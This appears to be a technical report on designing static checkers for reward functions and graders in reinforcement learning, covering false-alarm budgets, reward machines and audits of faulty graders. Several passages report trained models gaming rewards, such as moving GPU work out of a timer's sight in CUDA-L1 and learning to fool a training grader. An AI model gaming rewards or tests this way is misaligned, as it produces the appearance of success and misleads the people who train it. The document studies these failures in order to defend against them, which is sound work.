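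DRLinter is a static analyzer that checks the learning program, not the reward. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, collected 761 questions and bug reports from two websites for programmers, found 27 relevant faults, and sorted them into 11 types. In one type, the program never tries random actions and so never discovers better ones. DRLinter translates a program into a graph of its main parts and searches the graph for patterns that match these types. None of the 11 types concerns the reward function. Three developers in a follow-up survey brought up how the problem is defined, including its rewards, but the researchers replied that these issues were not directly faults in the program.

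DRLinter had 100 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall on 21 programs. All 21 were faulty, so the test does not show how often the tool would raise an alarm on a correct program. The researchers had also made 15 of the programs themselves by inserting faults from the collection they based the rules on. NeuraLint, a tool by largely the same researchers, applies the same technique to neural networks in general and does not examine rewards either.

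Language models can read a task description and compare it with the grader. OpenAI's filter for SWE-bench Pro, which used models in this way, is one of the few such tools with enough published data to calculate precision. Engineers confirmed 87 per cent of its 286 reports and an agent review confirmed 70 per cent, so the share of false positives was 13 or 30 per cent. A share of 13 per cent would meet Coverity's target of 20 per cent but not Google's limit of 10 per cent. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have inclined them to agree with it. The filter's recall is unknown.

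Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* allows a rough guess at recall, the share of faulty problems found, for another review of this kind. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch had corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems. If all the early flags were valid, the review had found about 80 per cent of the faulty problems by May, and fewer if some were not. Its recall for fatal errors was higher if some of the later corrections fixed errors that were not fatal.

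A model can also attack a grader instead of reading it. A wrong answer that the grader accepts proves that the grader is faulty, but it is hard to establish that the answer is wrong. In the first version of Rajan's audit, 14 of the 49 tasks appeared to accept wrong changes. Three of those 14 (21 per cent) were false positives, because the only successful "attack" was the correct fix. When the attacker could not see part of the correct fix, 28 of its 91 successful attacks were correct solutions.

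Models did worse at judging repairs. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong changes, but 62 per cent of the tests that ran also rejected the correct fix. A second model then judged whether the new tests worked. Running the tests showed whether 61 of its positive verdicts were right, and only 31 were, a precision of 51 per cent.

One of Rajan's checks needs no language model. It damages a correct scientific result in a known way, such as by scaling it or shuffling its rows, and gives it to the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted a result that was clearly wrong. One of them still gave full reward after the check had replaced the locations in a table with "not a number", because the grader looked only at the number of rows and the smallest value.

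### Why correct reward code would trigger reports

The truth of a report about reward code can depend on code that the checker has not read. The simulator's tilt limit made one report on the warehouse robot false, and changes to the simulator could make the two true reports false as well. If the simulator modeled a small standby current in idle motors, the energy would never be zero and the division would be safe. If the simulator ended the episode at the checkpoint, the robot could collect the bonus only once.

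Whether a fault affects the trained agent also depends on the training algorithm. In 12 of the runs by Gou and Lu, the corrupted value was a robot's final observation after a fall. The algorithm they used never reads that value, so the fault had no effect, but a different algorithm might have learned from it.

A second source of false alarms is code that looks wrong but is deliberate, like the warehouse robot's large penalty and disabled jolt term. Experiments produce many more such cases. Moumni and colleagues kept an old version of their reward alongside a corrected one, with a switch between them, to measure the effect of the correction. A report about a known flaw in the old version would be correct but useless. The real mistake was that a line limiting the reward to between −2 and 1, meant only for the corrected version, applied to both. The line looks harmless, so a checker could identify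 the mistake only with information about the experiment's design.

The greatest difficulty is that reward code usually has no written standard of correctness comparable to the C standard, which Astrée could use. For a grader, the closest substitutes are the task description and a reference solution, and each can be incomplete or wrong. In Rajan's SWE-smith sample, 169 of the 873 rewarded changes gave a different result from the reference solution on a case that the description mentions. The first model reviewer judged 60 of these wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear, so a tool that reported all 169 as faults would have a false-positive share of at least 54 per cent. Many of the harmless differences were in the order or formatting of the output. In 15 cases, the rewarded change followed the description more closely than the reference solution did.

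Checkers that block suspicious behavior during training can also raise false alarms. Some environments in *Avalon-M1* ask for a program written from scratch and reject programs that contain forbidden components, but some of these checks blocked honest work. The team concluded that checks during a run should mostly record a warning instead of blocking the agent.

### Who would read the reports

Google could measure its developers' reactions from thousands of clicks a day, but the evidence on people who write reward code is limited to a small survey and research teams' accounts of their own projects.

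Nikanjam and colleagues surveyed 8 researchers and 11 developers, 9 per cent of those they had contacted. Some said the standard frameworks were too complicated and they preferred to write everything from scratch. One recommended keeping a whole program in a single file because it is easier to debug, and a single file is also convenient for an analyzer. At Airbus, a correction for one program removed false alarms in another, but this would rarely happen with programs written from scratch because they share little structure.

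Participants also complained that results vary greatly with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, which makes faults hard to notice. In a simulated pendulum task, Gou and Lu found that corrupting a single value shifted the final score by a median of 15 points. The scores of correct runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 11, so a researcher who saw the lower score would have little reason to suspect the code. In another test, they replaced every reward with zero. Because rewards in this task are never positive, the training log showed a perfect score of 0, although the agents' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

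On small projects, the person who writes the reward code often also runs the experiments and would have to read a tool's reports. Moumni and two colleagues had a fixed computing budget that allowed seven seeds per configuration, and they found the faults after the experiments had produced results. They then wrote an eight-item checklist for similar projects. When they later regenerated their results, the checklist caught two new faults, but three others were of kinds it does not cover.

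Rajan, who worked alone, had two undetected faults in the audit program itself, neither of which produced an error message. In one, the program looked up incorrect solutions by their position in a results file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 solutions it retrieved were not the ones it was supposed to repair. A reward checker for code like this would have to be useful on its first run, because the project may be over before anyone adapts the checker to it.

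Large projects can put more work into checking. Rajan cites an overhaul of SWE-bench Pro in which engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about half an hour for every task in the set. After the overhaul, Rajan's attacker still found wrong solutions that passed for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

The *Avalon-M1* team edited its environments and added new ones during training. By the end of the run, attempts averaged two and a half hours, and many took about five. A fault in the reward can therefore waste a lot of computing before anyone sees its effects. If a tool reported faults with each edit, the reports would reach someone already working on the code, as they do at Google and Facebook.

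That reader may increasingly be a program. The agents in *RSI-Forge* wrote, reviewed and tested the environments, using a median of 170 million tokens (pieces of text a few characters long) per accepted environment. Reviewing accounted for about 14 per cent of the tokens. A false alarm wastes such agents' computing time and may lead them to change correct reward code.

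## Calculating an alarm budget for a reward checker

An alarm budget is how many reports a checker can send, and what share of them can be false, before users stop reading them. Without deployment records for a reward checker, any budget has to start from assumptions. The calculation still shows how rarely a checker must flag correct code to stay within budget under each set of assumptions.

### From base rate to precision

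Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the checker's recall and *f* its false-alarm probability. Of all the places checked, a fraction *pr* is faulty and reported, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* is correct but reported anyway. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used it to study programs that search computer logs for signs of attack. He assumed a million log entries a day, with two attacks affecting ten entries each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every attack and flags only one harmless entry in 100,000 would still raise one false alarm for every two true ones. If it flagged one harmless entry in a thousand, 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. Recall affects precision much less.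 When Axelsson lowered recall from 100 to 70 per cent in the first case, precision fell only from about 66 to 58 per cent. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

Faults are probably far more common in reward code than attacks are in log files. The following example rests on three assumptions, none of them a measurement:

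- A research group writes or changes 1,000 checked places a week, such as divisions, bonuses and comparisons of answers.
- Ten of these places are faulty, a base rate of 1 per cent.
- The checker has a recall of 80 per cent.

The checker then makes 8 true reports a week. The table shows how many false reports it can also make under Google's limit of 10 per cent, Coverity's target of 20 per cent, and the 30 per cent rate above which Coverity's builders expected trouble.

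| False-positive share | False reports a week | Highest *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.20% |
| 30% | 3.4 | 0.35% |

Even a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent would produce about 50 false reports a week and a precision of 14 per cent.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) writes the same rule as odds. The odds that a report is true equal *r*/*f* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example, the odds that a place is faulty are 1 to 99 before the checker runs. To make four true reports for every false one, the checker must be 4 × 99, or 396, times as likely to flag a faulty place as a correct one. With an *f* of 5 per cent, it is only 16 times as likely.

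### Cost, time and trust

The number of false reports a group can tolerate depends on how much work each one takes to check, how much time the group has, and how long people keep trusting the tool.

The cost limit comes from a rule that meteorologists use for warnings. A precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* is worthwhile if the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill each lose an hour worth 10 dollars, or 60 dollars in total. A wolf would kill three sheep worth 600 dollars in total, so the villagers should run if the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten alarms might then be false.

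For a reward checker, *C* is the time needed to read a report and *L* is the time that a true report saves. Suppose that reading a report takes 15 minutes and that an undetected fault wastes an eight-hour day. (Fifteen minutes is the middle of the range that *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* gives for Tencent, based on interviews with five employees.) The checker then breaks even on time at a precision of 15/480, or about 3 per cent, which is 31 false reports for every true one.

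The time limit depends on how many reports people have time to read each week. Ten researchers who each set aside 30 minutes can read 20 reports. Since 8 are true, they have time for 12 false ones.

The trust limit is the share of false positives at which people stop taking reports seriously. In the industrial records, it is between 10 and 30 per cent for people who are free to ignore the tool.

| Limit | False reports a week | False-positive share | Highest *f* | True reports acted on |
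|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 248 | 97% | 25% | 0.3 of 8 |
| Time | 12 | 60% | 1.2% | 3.2 of 8 |
| Trust, at 30% | 3.4 | 30% | 0.35% | 5.6 of 8 |
| Trust, at 20% | 2.0 | 20% | 0.20% | 6.4 of 8 |
| Trust, at 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.09% | 7.2 of 8 |

Trust limits the number of false reports much more tightly than reading time does. Even at 30 per cent, the trust limit allows fewer than a third of the false reports that the group has time to read.

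The last column of the table uses a finding from *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). In the experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

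If researchers treated a checker's reports in the same way, at a precision of 14 per cent they would act on about one of the 8 true reports each week. The checker would save about 9 hours instead of the 64 it could save if they read every report. False reports would then do most of their damage by leading researchers to ignore true ones, rather than by wasting reading time.

The comparison has weaknesses. Researchers can skim a report and judge whether it looks plausible, so they should respond to true reports better than matching predicts. But they can also uninstall a checker, while the students had to put up with the alarms until the session ended. Matching also implies a gradual decline in response, so the experiment doesn't support a sharp threshold at 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

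Axelsson similarly expects a security officer to start ignoring alarms even when there are few enough to investigate every one. He cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most of them have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He notes that nobody had tested this effect in intrusion detection.

The order in which these limits apply can change. With fewer than five researchers, the group in the example could not read even the ten reports a week that a share of 20 per cent implies, so they would run out of time before they lost trust in the checker. For faults that show up quickly, the first limit is whether reading a report takes less time than it saves. If a division by zero stops the program within a minute of starting, a report that takes 15 minutes to read wastes time even if it is correct.

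The trust limit is also the least certain of the three. Research groups may be more patient than Coverity's potential customers, because the person who reads the report is often the one who would lose the training run. No published evidence settles this. If these readers tolerated any number of false alarms, the time limit of 60 per cent would apply instead.

### When an expensive run justifies more noise

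Suppose a fault would ruin a training run that costs 100,000 dollars, and an hour of a researcher's time costs 100 dollars. Reading one report then costs 25 dollars, and the cost limit falls to one true report in 4,000. This suggests that a group should accept far more false reports before a large run, but only if the people who receive the reports keep reading them.

Roulston and Smith worked out what happens when they do not. In their simplest model, a forecaster knows the probability of each storm and issues a warning whenever it is above a threshold *t*. All probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. The public heeds a fraction of the warnings that is also equal to *t*, so a forecaster who warns about unlikely storms soon has few listeners. When precautions cost almost nothing compared with the damage, the damage prevented is proportional to

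*t*(1 − *t*²)

where *t* is the fraction of warnings that people heed and 1 − *t*² is the fraction of storms that come with a warning. Lowering the threshold covers more storms but loses listeners. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent, and 21 per cent of the warnings are then false. The resemblance to Coverity's target is a coincidence, since Roulston and Smith chose these assumptions to keep the calculation simple. With a milder loss of trust and precautions that cost 1 per cent of the damage, the best threshold was about 30 per cent, still thirty times the cost limit.

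In this model, higher stakes don't justify more false alarms, because a warning is useless to someone who ignores it, however much is at stake. But if people heed the same fraction of warnings regardless of how many are false, the best threshold returns to *C*/*L*. An expensive run therefore justifies a noisy checker if the group assigns someone to read the reports.

At Tencent, a developer who considers a report false has to write down the reason, a second person checks it, and undecided cases go to a more senior reviewer. Each round takes about 10 minutes per report. With an *f* of 5 per cent, the checker in the example would make 58 reports, and about 50 of them would need a second round. The whole audit would take 18 hours and cost 1,800 dollars, which is little to spend on protecting a run worth 100,000 dollars.

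At these stakes, the group should worry more about the two faults that the checker misses. Finding one more fault that would ruin the run is worth the 1,250 dollars it would cost to read 50 more false reports at 15 minutes each. It might even be worth reading all 1,000 places without a checker, which would take 250 hours and cost 25,000 dollars. An audit before a large run should therefore use a more sensitive setting than everyday comments do, if the checker has one.

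### How the assumptions change the budget

The base rate has the largest effect on the budget. It is also the hardest number to find, because the audits of graders and training environments counted faulty tasks or wrongly rewarded solutions rather than faulty places in the code. The next table keeps recall at 80 per cent and varies the number of faults.

| Faulty places per 1,000 | Highest *f* for a 20% share | False-positive share if *f* is 5% |
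|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 86% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 54% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 36% |

A checker with an *f* of 5 per cent misses Coverity's target in every row. When one place in ten has a fault, it comes close to the level at which Coverity's builders expected trouble. A base rate that high might be realistic for the first draft of a complicated grader, but it is unlikely for code that a group has used for months.

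Halving the recall to 40 per cent also halves the permitted *f*, because there are half as many true reports to outweigh the false ones. A check that finds only a few faults must therefore raise very few false alarms.

Reading time affects the cost and time limits but not the trust limit. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged security warnings in a Java web application with the help of explanations from a language model, taking a median of 3.5 minutes per warning. At that speed, the ten researchers could read 85 reports a week, which would leave room for 77 false ones. Reading several reports in one sitting may save time, since the median fell from 5.1 minutes for the first warning to 1.2 for the fourth, but only people who worked quickly reached a fourth.

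However, the participants judged only 46 per cent of cases correctly with one version of the explanations and 53 per cent with another, counting "unsure" as wrong. Half of them had less than a year of experience with Java, and 14 had never used a security analyzer, so people who know the code should do better. But if researchers recognized only half of the true reports, the average true report would save four hours instead of eight, and the cost limit would double to 6 per cent.

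A language model that filters the reports lowers both *f* and *r*. Suppose LLM4PFA, the best method from the Tencent study, worked equally well on reward code, and the original checker had an *f* of 5 per cent.

| | True reports a week | False reports a week | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Filter with Claude Opus 4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Filter with GPT-4o | 6.0 | 1.0 | 14% |

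Filtering with GPT-4o would bring the noisy checker within Coverity's target, while Claude Opus 4 would keep more true reports but only just reach 30 per cent. The Tencent reports concerned faults that the programming language defines as errors. Filtering would probably work less well on reports about a misplaced bonus, because the model has to guess what the author wanted.

### What a handful of reports can prove

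After choosing a budget, a group needs to know whether its checker stays within it. Suppose researchers examine the first ten reports and find that one is false. The observed share of false reports is 10 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the checker is almost always right or is wrong nearly half the time.

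To rule out a share of false reports above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the group would need 29 true reports in a row. If the share were exactly 10 per cent, a run of 29 would have a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. If one report were false, the group would need 46 reports in total, including the false one. For a limit of 20 per cent, 14 true reports in a row are enough, and for a limit of 30 per cent, 9 are enough.

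A good check will often fail this test by bad luck. If 5 per cent of its reports are false in the long run, which is half the limit, it has only a 23 per cent chance of producing 29 true reports in a row.

Collecting enough reports takes even longer for individual checks. If a checker has ten checks and makes ten reports a week, each check averages one report a week. Collecting 29 reports for one check then takes more than half a year, and the project may be over by then. Google doesn't have this problem even with its rarer checks. Sadowski and colleagues list one for Java format strings that produced only about six findings a day, yet 561 different people clicked PLEASE FIX on its comments in 2014 and 35 clicked NOT USEFUL.

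A small group could ask readers for a verdict on every report instead of waiting for clicks, but some verdicts will be wrong. If readers wrongly reject one true report in five, a check that never makes a false report has only a 0.2 per cent chance of getting 29 favorable verdicts in a row, so the group would almost certainly conclude that the check had failed.

Counting fixes does not solve the problem. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, points out that a low fix rate can mean either that a rule raises many false alarms or that developers cannot act on its reports. A group with only a few reports a month also could not establish that the rate was low.

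### Testing checks on a shared collection

A small group should test a check before anyone has to rely on it, as Google and Facebook do on their own code. One research group has too little reward code for such a test, but many groups could build a shared collection of it.

The group can calculate how many correct places it needs in the same way as for the run of 29 reports. If a checker flags none of *n* correct places, and (1 − *f*)ⁿ is below 5 per cent for some value of *f*, the group can rule out that value. To show that *f* is below 0.2 per cent, the checker has to pass about 1,500 correct places without a false alarm. For 0.09 per cent, it has to pass about 3,300. If a reward function contains ten checked places on average, the group needs 150 to 330 functions for the test.

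If faults are rare, nearly all places are correct, so people could estimate the false alarm rate by counting the places and examining only the ones that the checker flags. Measuring recall is more work because someone has to know where the faults are, so the collection would need faults that others have already found and documented, such as those from the audits of training environments.

The false-positive share depends on the base rate, so a collection with many known faults would make a checker look better than it is in everyday use. A group should therefore take *f* and *r* from the collection but calculate the share with its own base rate.

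Two further problems make 1,500 places a minimum. The calculation assumes that places are independent, but a library function that the checker handles incorrectly can cause false alarms wherever it occurs, so 150 functions from one project provide much less evidence than 150 from different projects. The permitted *f* also applies to all the checks combined. If ten checks examine every place, each can use only a tenth of the budget on average, and a group that adds checks one at a time has to retest the combined total.

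### Provisional budgets

The table below gives budgets for the group with 1,000 checked places a week. The last column shows how many correct places a checker must pass without a false alarm to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets the limit.

| Use | True reports | False reports allowed | False-positive share | Highest *f* | Correct places in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check, which stops a run from starting | 1 a week | 1 in three months | 7% | 0.008% | 39,000 |
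| Comment on a code change | 8 a week | 1 to 2 a week | 10–20% | 0.09–0.2% | 1,500–3,300 |
| Audit before a large run | 8 per audit | About 50 per audit | 86% | 5% | 60 |

The budget for blocking checks assumes that they find only one of the ten weekly faults, because a check has to be narrow to be this reliable. The limit of one false report in three months is a judgment about how often researchers would tolerate a tool that stops correct work. Nobody is likely to assemble 39,000 places to test such a check, so it should block a run only if there is also a reason, based on the programming language or the training library, why the flagged code cannot be right, as with the swapped arguments that Google's Java compiler rejects.

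For comments on code changes, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent is the safer aim, and 20 per cent is the most that the industrial records support for readers who can ignore the tool. These rates are averages, so some weeks will be worse. A checker that averages two false reports a week will make five or more in about one week out of nineteen, even if the false reports are independent. If that happens in the first week, researchers may stop using the checker.

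The audit budget applies only if the group assigns people to read every report and gives them enough time, about 18 hours in the example. Otherwise, the 58 reports would exceed both the time limit and the trust limit.

A group can replace part of the guesswork with its own counts fairly soon. The permitted *f* depends almost entirely on the product of base rate and recall, *pr*, which is the number of true reports per checked place. Researchers can count true reports without knowing how many faults the checker misses. If a group finds only 2 true reports per 1,000 places instead of 8, and 20 per cent of reports may be false, the budget allows one false report every two weeks and the permitted *f* falls to 0.05 per cent.

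## Design choices for a reward checker

Besides setting an alarm budget, the designers of a reward checker have to decide which faults it should look for, who should read its reports and what each report should contain. Industrial users of static analysis made these choices differently, because Airbus wanted a proof and the software companies wanted fixes. Each recommendation below is therefore labeled by the evidence for it. "Supported by a record" means that somebody used the practice on reward code and published the outcome, "inferred by analogy" means that it worked for ordinary software, and "untested" means that nobody appears to have tried it.

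### A sound checker for a restricted language

Astrée reached zero false alarms on programs that all had the same structure and used only part of the C language. People would have to write rewards in a smaller language than Python to give a reward checker similar conditions. The obvious candidate is reward machines, the small state machines described at the start, which need two states to express the warehouse robot's bonus.

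| State | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus unpaid | Robot is at the checkpoint | 10 | Bonus paid |
| Bonus paid | Robot is at the checkpoint | 0 | Bonus paid |

The original Python function behaves like a one-state machine that gives 10 points each time it returns to that state. A checker can examine every loop in a finite machine and report any whose rewards add up to more than zero. It would report the one-state version and accept the version in the table. Some of these loops are intended, such as one that rewards each parcel delivered, so a sound checker would still raise false alarms.

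The function's other terms could use simple arithmetic on inputs with stated ranges. The 500-step episode limit would bound any running total, much as Delmas and Souyris bounded their program's counters by limiting the number of passes through the main loop.

Certification gave Airbus a reason to accept such restrictions. Research groups might accept them because *Reward Machines* found that agents learn from less experience when they can use the structure of the reward. If people adopted a restricted language to speed up training, a checker would be a by-product.

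The main drawback of reward machines is that they cannot express every reward. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) states that they cannot handle any problem that involves counting how often the agent reaches a state. Strictly, this is true only of counts without an upper limit. In a 500-step episode, a machine with 501 states could count visits from 0 to 500, but two such counters would need 501², or 251,001, states. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) adds that reward machines cannot express conditions with parameters either. An example would be a rule that applies separately to each parcel in a changing set.

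Researchers have proposed richer languages, but these are harder to check. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a reward machine with two or more unlimited counters can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. Undecidability then rules out a perfect analyzer for it, as it does for Python. The paper instead adds a single stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible. A checker can still work out which states such a machine can reach.

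Even a perfect check of the reward machine would not cover the Python code that decides whether the robot is at the checkpoint. Most graders for language models could not be written in these languages because they have to run other programs. Groups that already use reward machines should check every loop (inferred by analogy), but nothing in the records justifies rewriting a working grader for this purpose.

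### An unsound checker for ordinary Python

Coverity, Google and Facebook all chose analyzers that miss some faults but work on existing code. At least one project has made the same choice for reward code. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. For each task, one coding agent built the starting state and the finished state, and another wrote the reward function in Python without seeing the first agent's scripts.

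A static scan examined each reward function as soon as the agent had written it. It searched the text and the syntax tree for six forbidden patterns:

- setting a verification flag to true without computing anything
- giving a flag a constant value and then adding it to the score
- returning a fixed score of 0.5 or 1 without inspecting the environment
- awarding points because a file exists, without checking its contents
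- starting an external program
- claiming in a comment that something is correct, without code that checks it

Any match ended the round and went back to the agent as feedback. The reward function also had to return 1 on the finished state and 0 on the starting state. The pipeline discarded any task that still failed after five rounds.

The scan avoids most arguments about false alarms because it enforces a ban. A report that a reward function starts an external program is correct even if the program is harmless. The agent can rewrite the function without getting annoyed. A list of banned patterns is thus a mild language restriction that leaves most of Python available.

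The scan also leaves many faults undetected. Later filters, which used language models and trial runs, rejected about 4,400 tasks that had passed the scan and the two-state test. Many of these had ambiguous instructions or no solution, so better analysis of the reward code would not have caught them all. None of the six patterns occurs in the warehouse robot's reward function, so the scan would miss the repeatable bonus.

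Designers of a checker for general use should therefore make it read ordinary Python, accept that it will miss faults, and start with a short list of bans supported by a record. The record shows that such a scan can work as part of a large pipeline, but it doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

### Why missed faults may cost more in reward code

In ordinary software, a fault that requires an unusual input may stay rare for years, but training can make such a fault in a reward function common. If an agent happens on a state that gives too much reward, the training algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely, so the agent returns more often and collects more of the excess reward. This is a reason to favor recall, since a single missed fault can change what the agent learns.

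Some training methods strengthen the effect. A common method for language models generates several answers to the same task and gives each one the weight

(*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *r* is the answer's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful answer has a weight of 1. If only one answer earns 1, its weight is 2.65. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write programs for graphics processors, explains why this matters for difficult tasks. When the model cannot solve a task, an answer that cheats is probably the only one with any reward, and training reinforces it disproportionately.

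*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a case from similar work, in which the reward was the speed of the model's program relative to a reference program. The timer measured only one of the queues in which a graphics processor runs its work. In an early version, 82 of 250 programs moved work into other queues, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop this, so the researchers made the timer wait for every queue.

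The paper says such faults cannot be anticipated before training. That may have been true of this fault in 2025, but other projects can now look for it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of program, found work hidden from its timer in 2.5 per cent of submissions. Facebook's engineers wrote rules for Zoncolan from a list of severe past faults, and developers could add rules to a reward checker in the same way (inferred by analogy).

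Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the argument in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by building different errors into a grader that marked arithmetic problems correctly. Random errors only delayed training, as did an error that rejected correct answers in a certain format. Errors that accepted wrong answers in a predictable way did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about training step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers collapsed to almost zero. A collapse was possible even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

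These results support high recall for faults that give too much reward, but support it much less for faults that give too little. A checker could rank reports of excess reward first, though this is untested.

This damage does not always occur, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 short programming tasks. One version of each model was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and another was rewarded using roughly a hundred different tests per task. Some wrong programs earned rewards under the original tests throughout training, but their share did not grow over 400 steps. In the main experiment, the model trained with more tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks.

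The two studies may disagree because one trick worked on every arithmetic problem in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, while each weak test in Zhang's accepted its own set of wrong programs. Model size and training time do not explain the difference, since one of Egashira and colleagues' models was about as small as Zhang's and the damage appeared within the first 50 steps. If the shared trick is the reason, a checker should prioritize grading code that many tasks share over the tests for a single task, though this is untested.

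### The case for precision

High recall helps little if the false alarms that come with it lead researchers to stop reading the checker's reports. At the 14 per cent precision in the earlier budget example, researchers who respond in proportion to a tool's reliability would act on only about one in seven of the true reports.

Faults that the checker misses may also show up during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) repeatedly sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the model's answers too. After about 450 iterations, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which revealed that the model had learned to fool the training grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching sampled attempts for suspicious passes and for similar programs that received different grades. In *CUDA-L1*, another model inspected the code when the reward jumped suddenly.

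These methods can only find a fault after the agent has run into it, when the group has already used some of its computing budget. They can also miss faults that cause no visible change. The wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's experiment were at their long-run level from the first steps, so the reward curve showed no jump. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing known leaks before training was not sufficient, because improving agents may find shortcuts that people did not anticipate.

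Because each approach catches faults that the other misses, an everyday checker need not find every fault. It should favor precision in comments that researchers are free to ignore, but favor recall in an audit before an expensive run, when a fault found late would do the most harm and the group can assign someone to read every report (inferred by analogy). Facebook made a similar distinction by sending Zoncolan's doubtful reports to security specialists.

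### When to report and to whom

Facebook's experience suggests that a checker should report a fault while the programmer is still working on the code. Many research groups have no formal code review, so the nearest equivalent to a review comment is one that appears when someone saves or commits a changed reward file. Wang and colleagues' scan supports this timing for coding agents, but the recommendation for human readers is an inference by analogy.

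A change to other code can make a reward file faulty. For example, if someone edits the simulator so that it no longer ends an episode at the checkpoint, an agent can collect a previously safe bonus repeatedly. The checker should therefore also run when someone changes code that the reward depends on. This recommendation is based on an analogy with Infer, which reanalyzes the procedures that depend on an edited one. The checker's comment should go to the person who made the change, even if someone else wrote the reward.

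Before an expensive run, the group should assign someone other than the author to read the reward code. This reader can also review reports that the author dismissed, as Tencent's second reviewers do. Nobody has published a test of such an audit for reward code, so this recommendation is also an inference by analogy.

A separate list for specialists makes sense only if an organization has people who maintain graders or simulators full time. By analogy with Facebook's security engineers, I infer that these specialists could try out new checks and let the reliable ones post comments. A small group could instead try new checks on a shared collection of reward code.

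### Failing examples

A failing example is a concrete case, attached to a report, in which the reward code shows the reported fault. For the repeatable bonus, it could be a short program.

```python
s = State(progress=0, energy=1, at_checkpoint=True,
          jerk=0, tilt=0, hit_person=False)
sum(reward(s) for _ in range(500))     # 5000.0
```

If a reward checker includes a runnable example with a report, the researcher can run it in a second and see, say, a robot earn 5,000 points without moving. Coverity's users often rejected true reports because they could not follow the reasoning. An example lets the researcher check the result before following the reasoning.

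But this program calls only the reward function. A similar program with a tilt of 180 degrees would return about −105,000 and appear to confirm the alarm, even though the alarm is false because the simulator never produces that tilt. A convincing example must include a list of actions that reaches the state in the simulator. If the checker cannot find one, the report may still be true. Delmas and Souyris warn of the same problem with the small programs they used to study Astrée's alarms. An alarm that disappears in the small program is probably false, but the small program may not match the original.

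The evidence for attaching examples is relatively good. Rajan removed false alarms by comparing suspected exploits with the reference solution. In a later version of the audit, 290 of 324 wrong changes came with a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong change fails. A researcher can repair the grader by adding such a test. However, language models made all the final judgments that the changes were wrong. Requiring a test for every report would also have hidden the other 34 wrong changes. A checker should attach an example whenever it can (supported by a record), and keep reports without one for the audit (untested).

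An example can also show that a task's tests contradict its description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) had a language model translate the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests. The model translated the tests separately, and a program called Lean checked whether the two translations disagreed on a concrete input. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol using this method with the same model acting as a judge, on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. The detection rates follow from the other published figures.

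| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions detected | 57% | 60% |
| Contradictions missed | 8% | 40% |
| Inconclusive | 35% | 0% |
| Unmodified tasks reported | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard attached a proof to most of its detections, but this did not make its reports more reliable than the judge's. If one task in ten contained a contradiction, 49 per cent of SpecGuard's reports would be false, compared with 26 per cent of the judge's. The true shares may be lower, since some unmodified tasks may contain real contradictions. Lean can verify only that the two translations disagree, not whether they are faithful. A manual audit found that 52 of 60 proofs rested on faithful translations.

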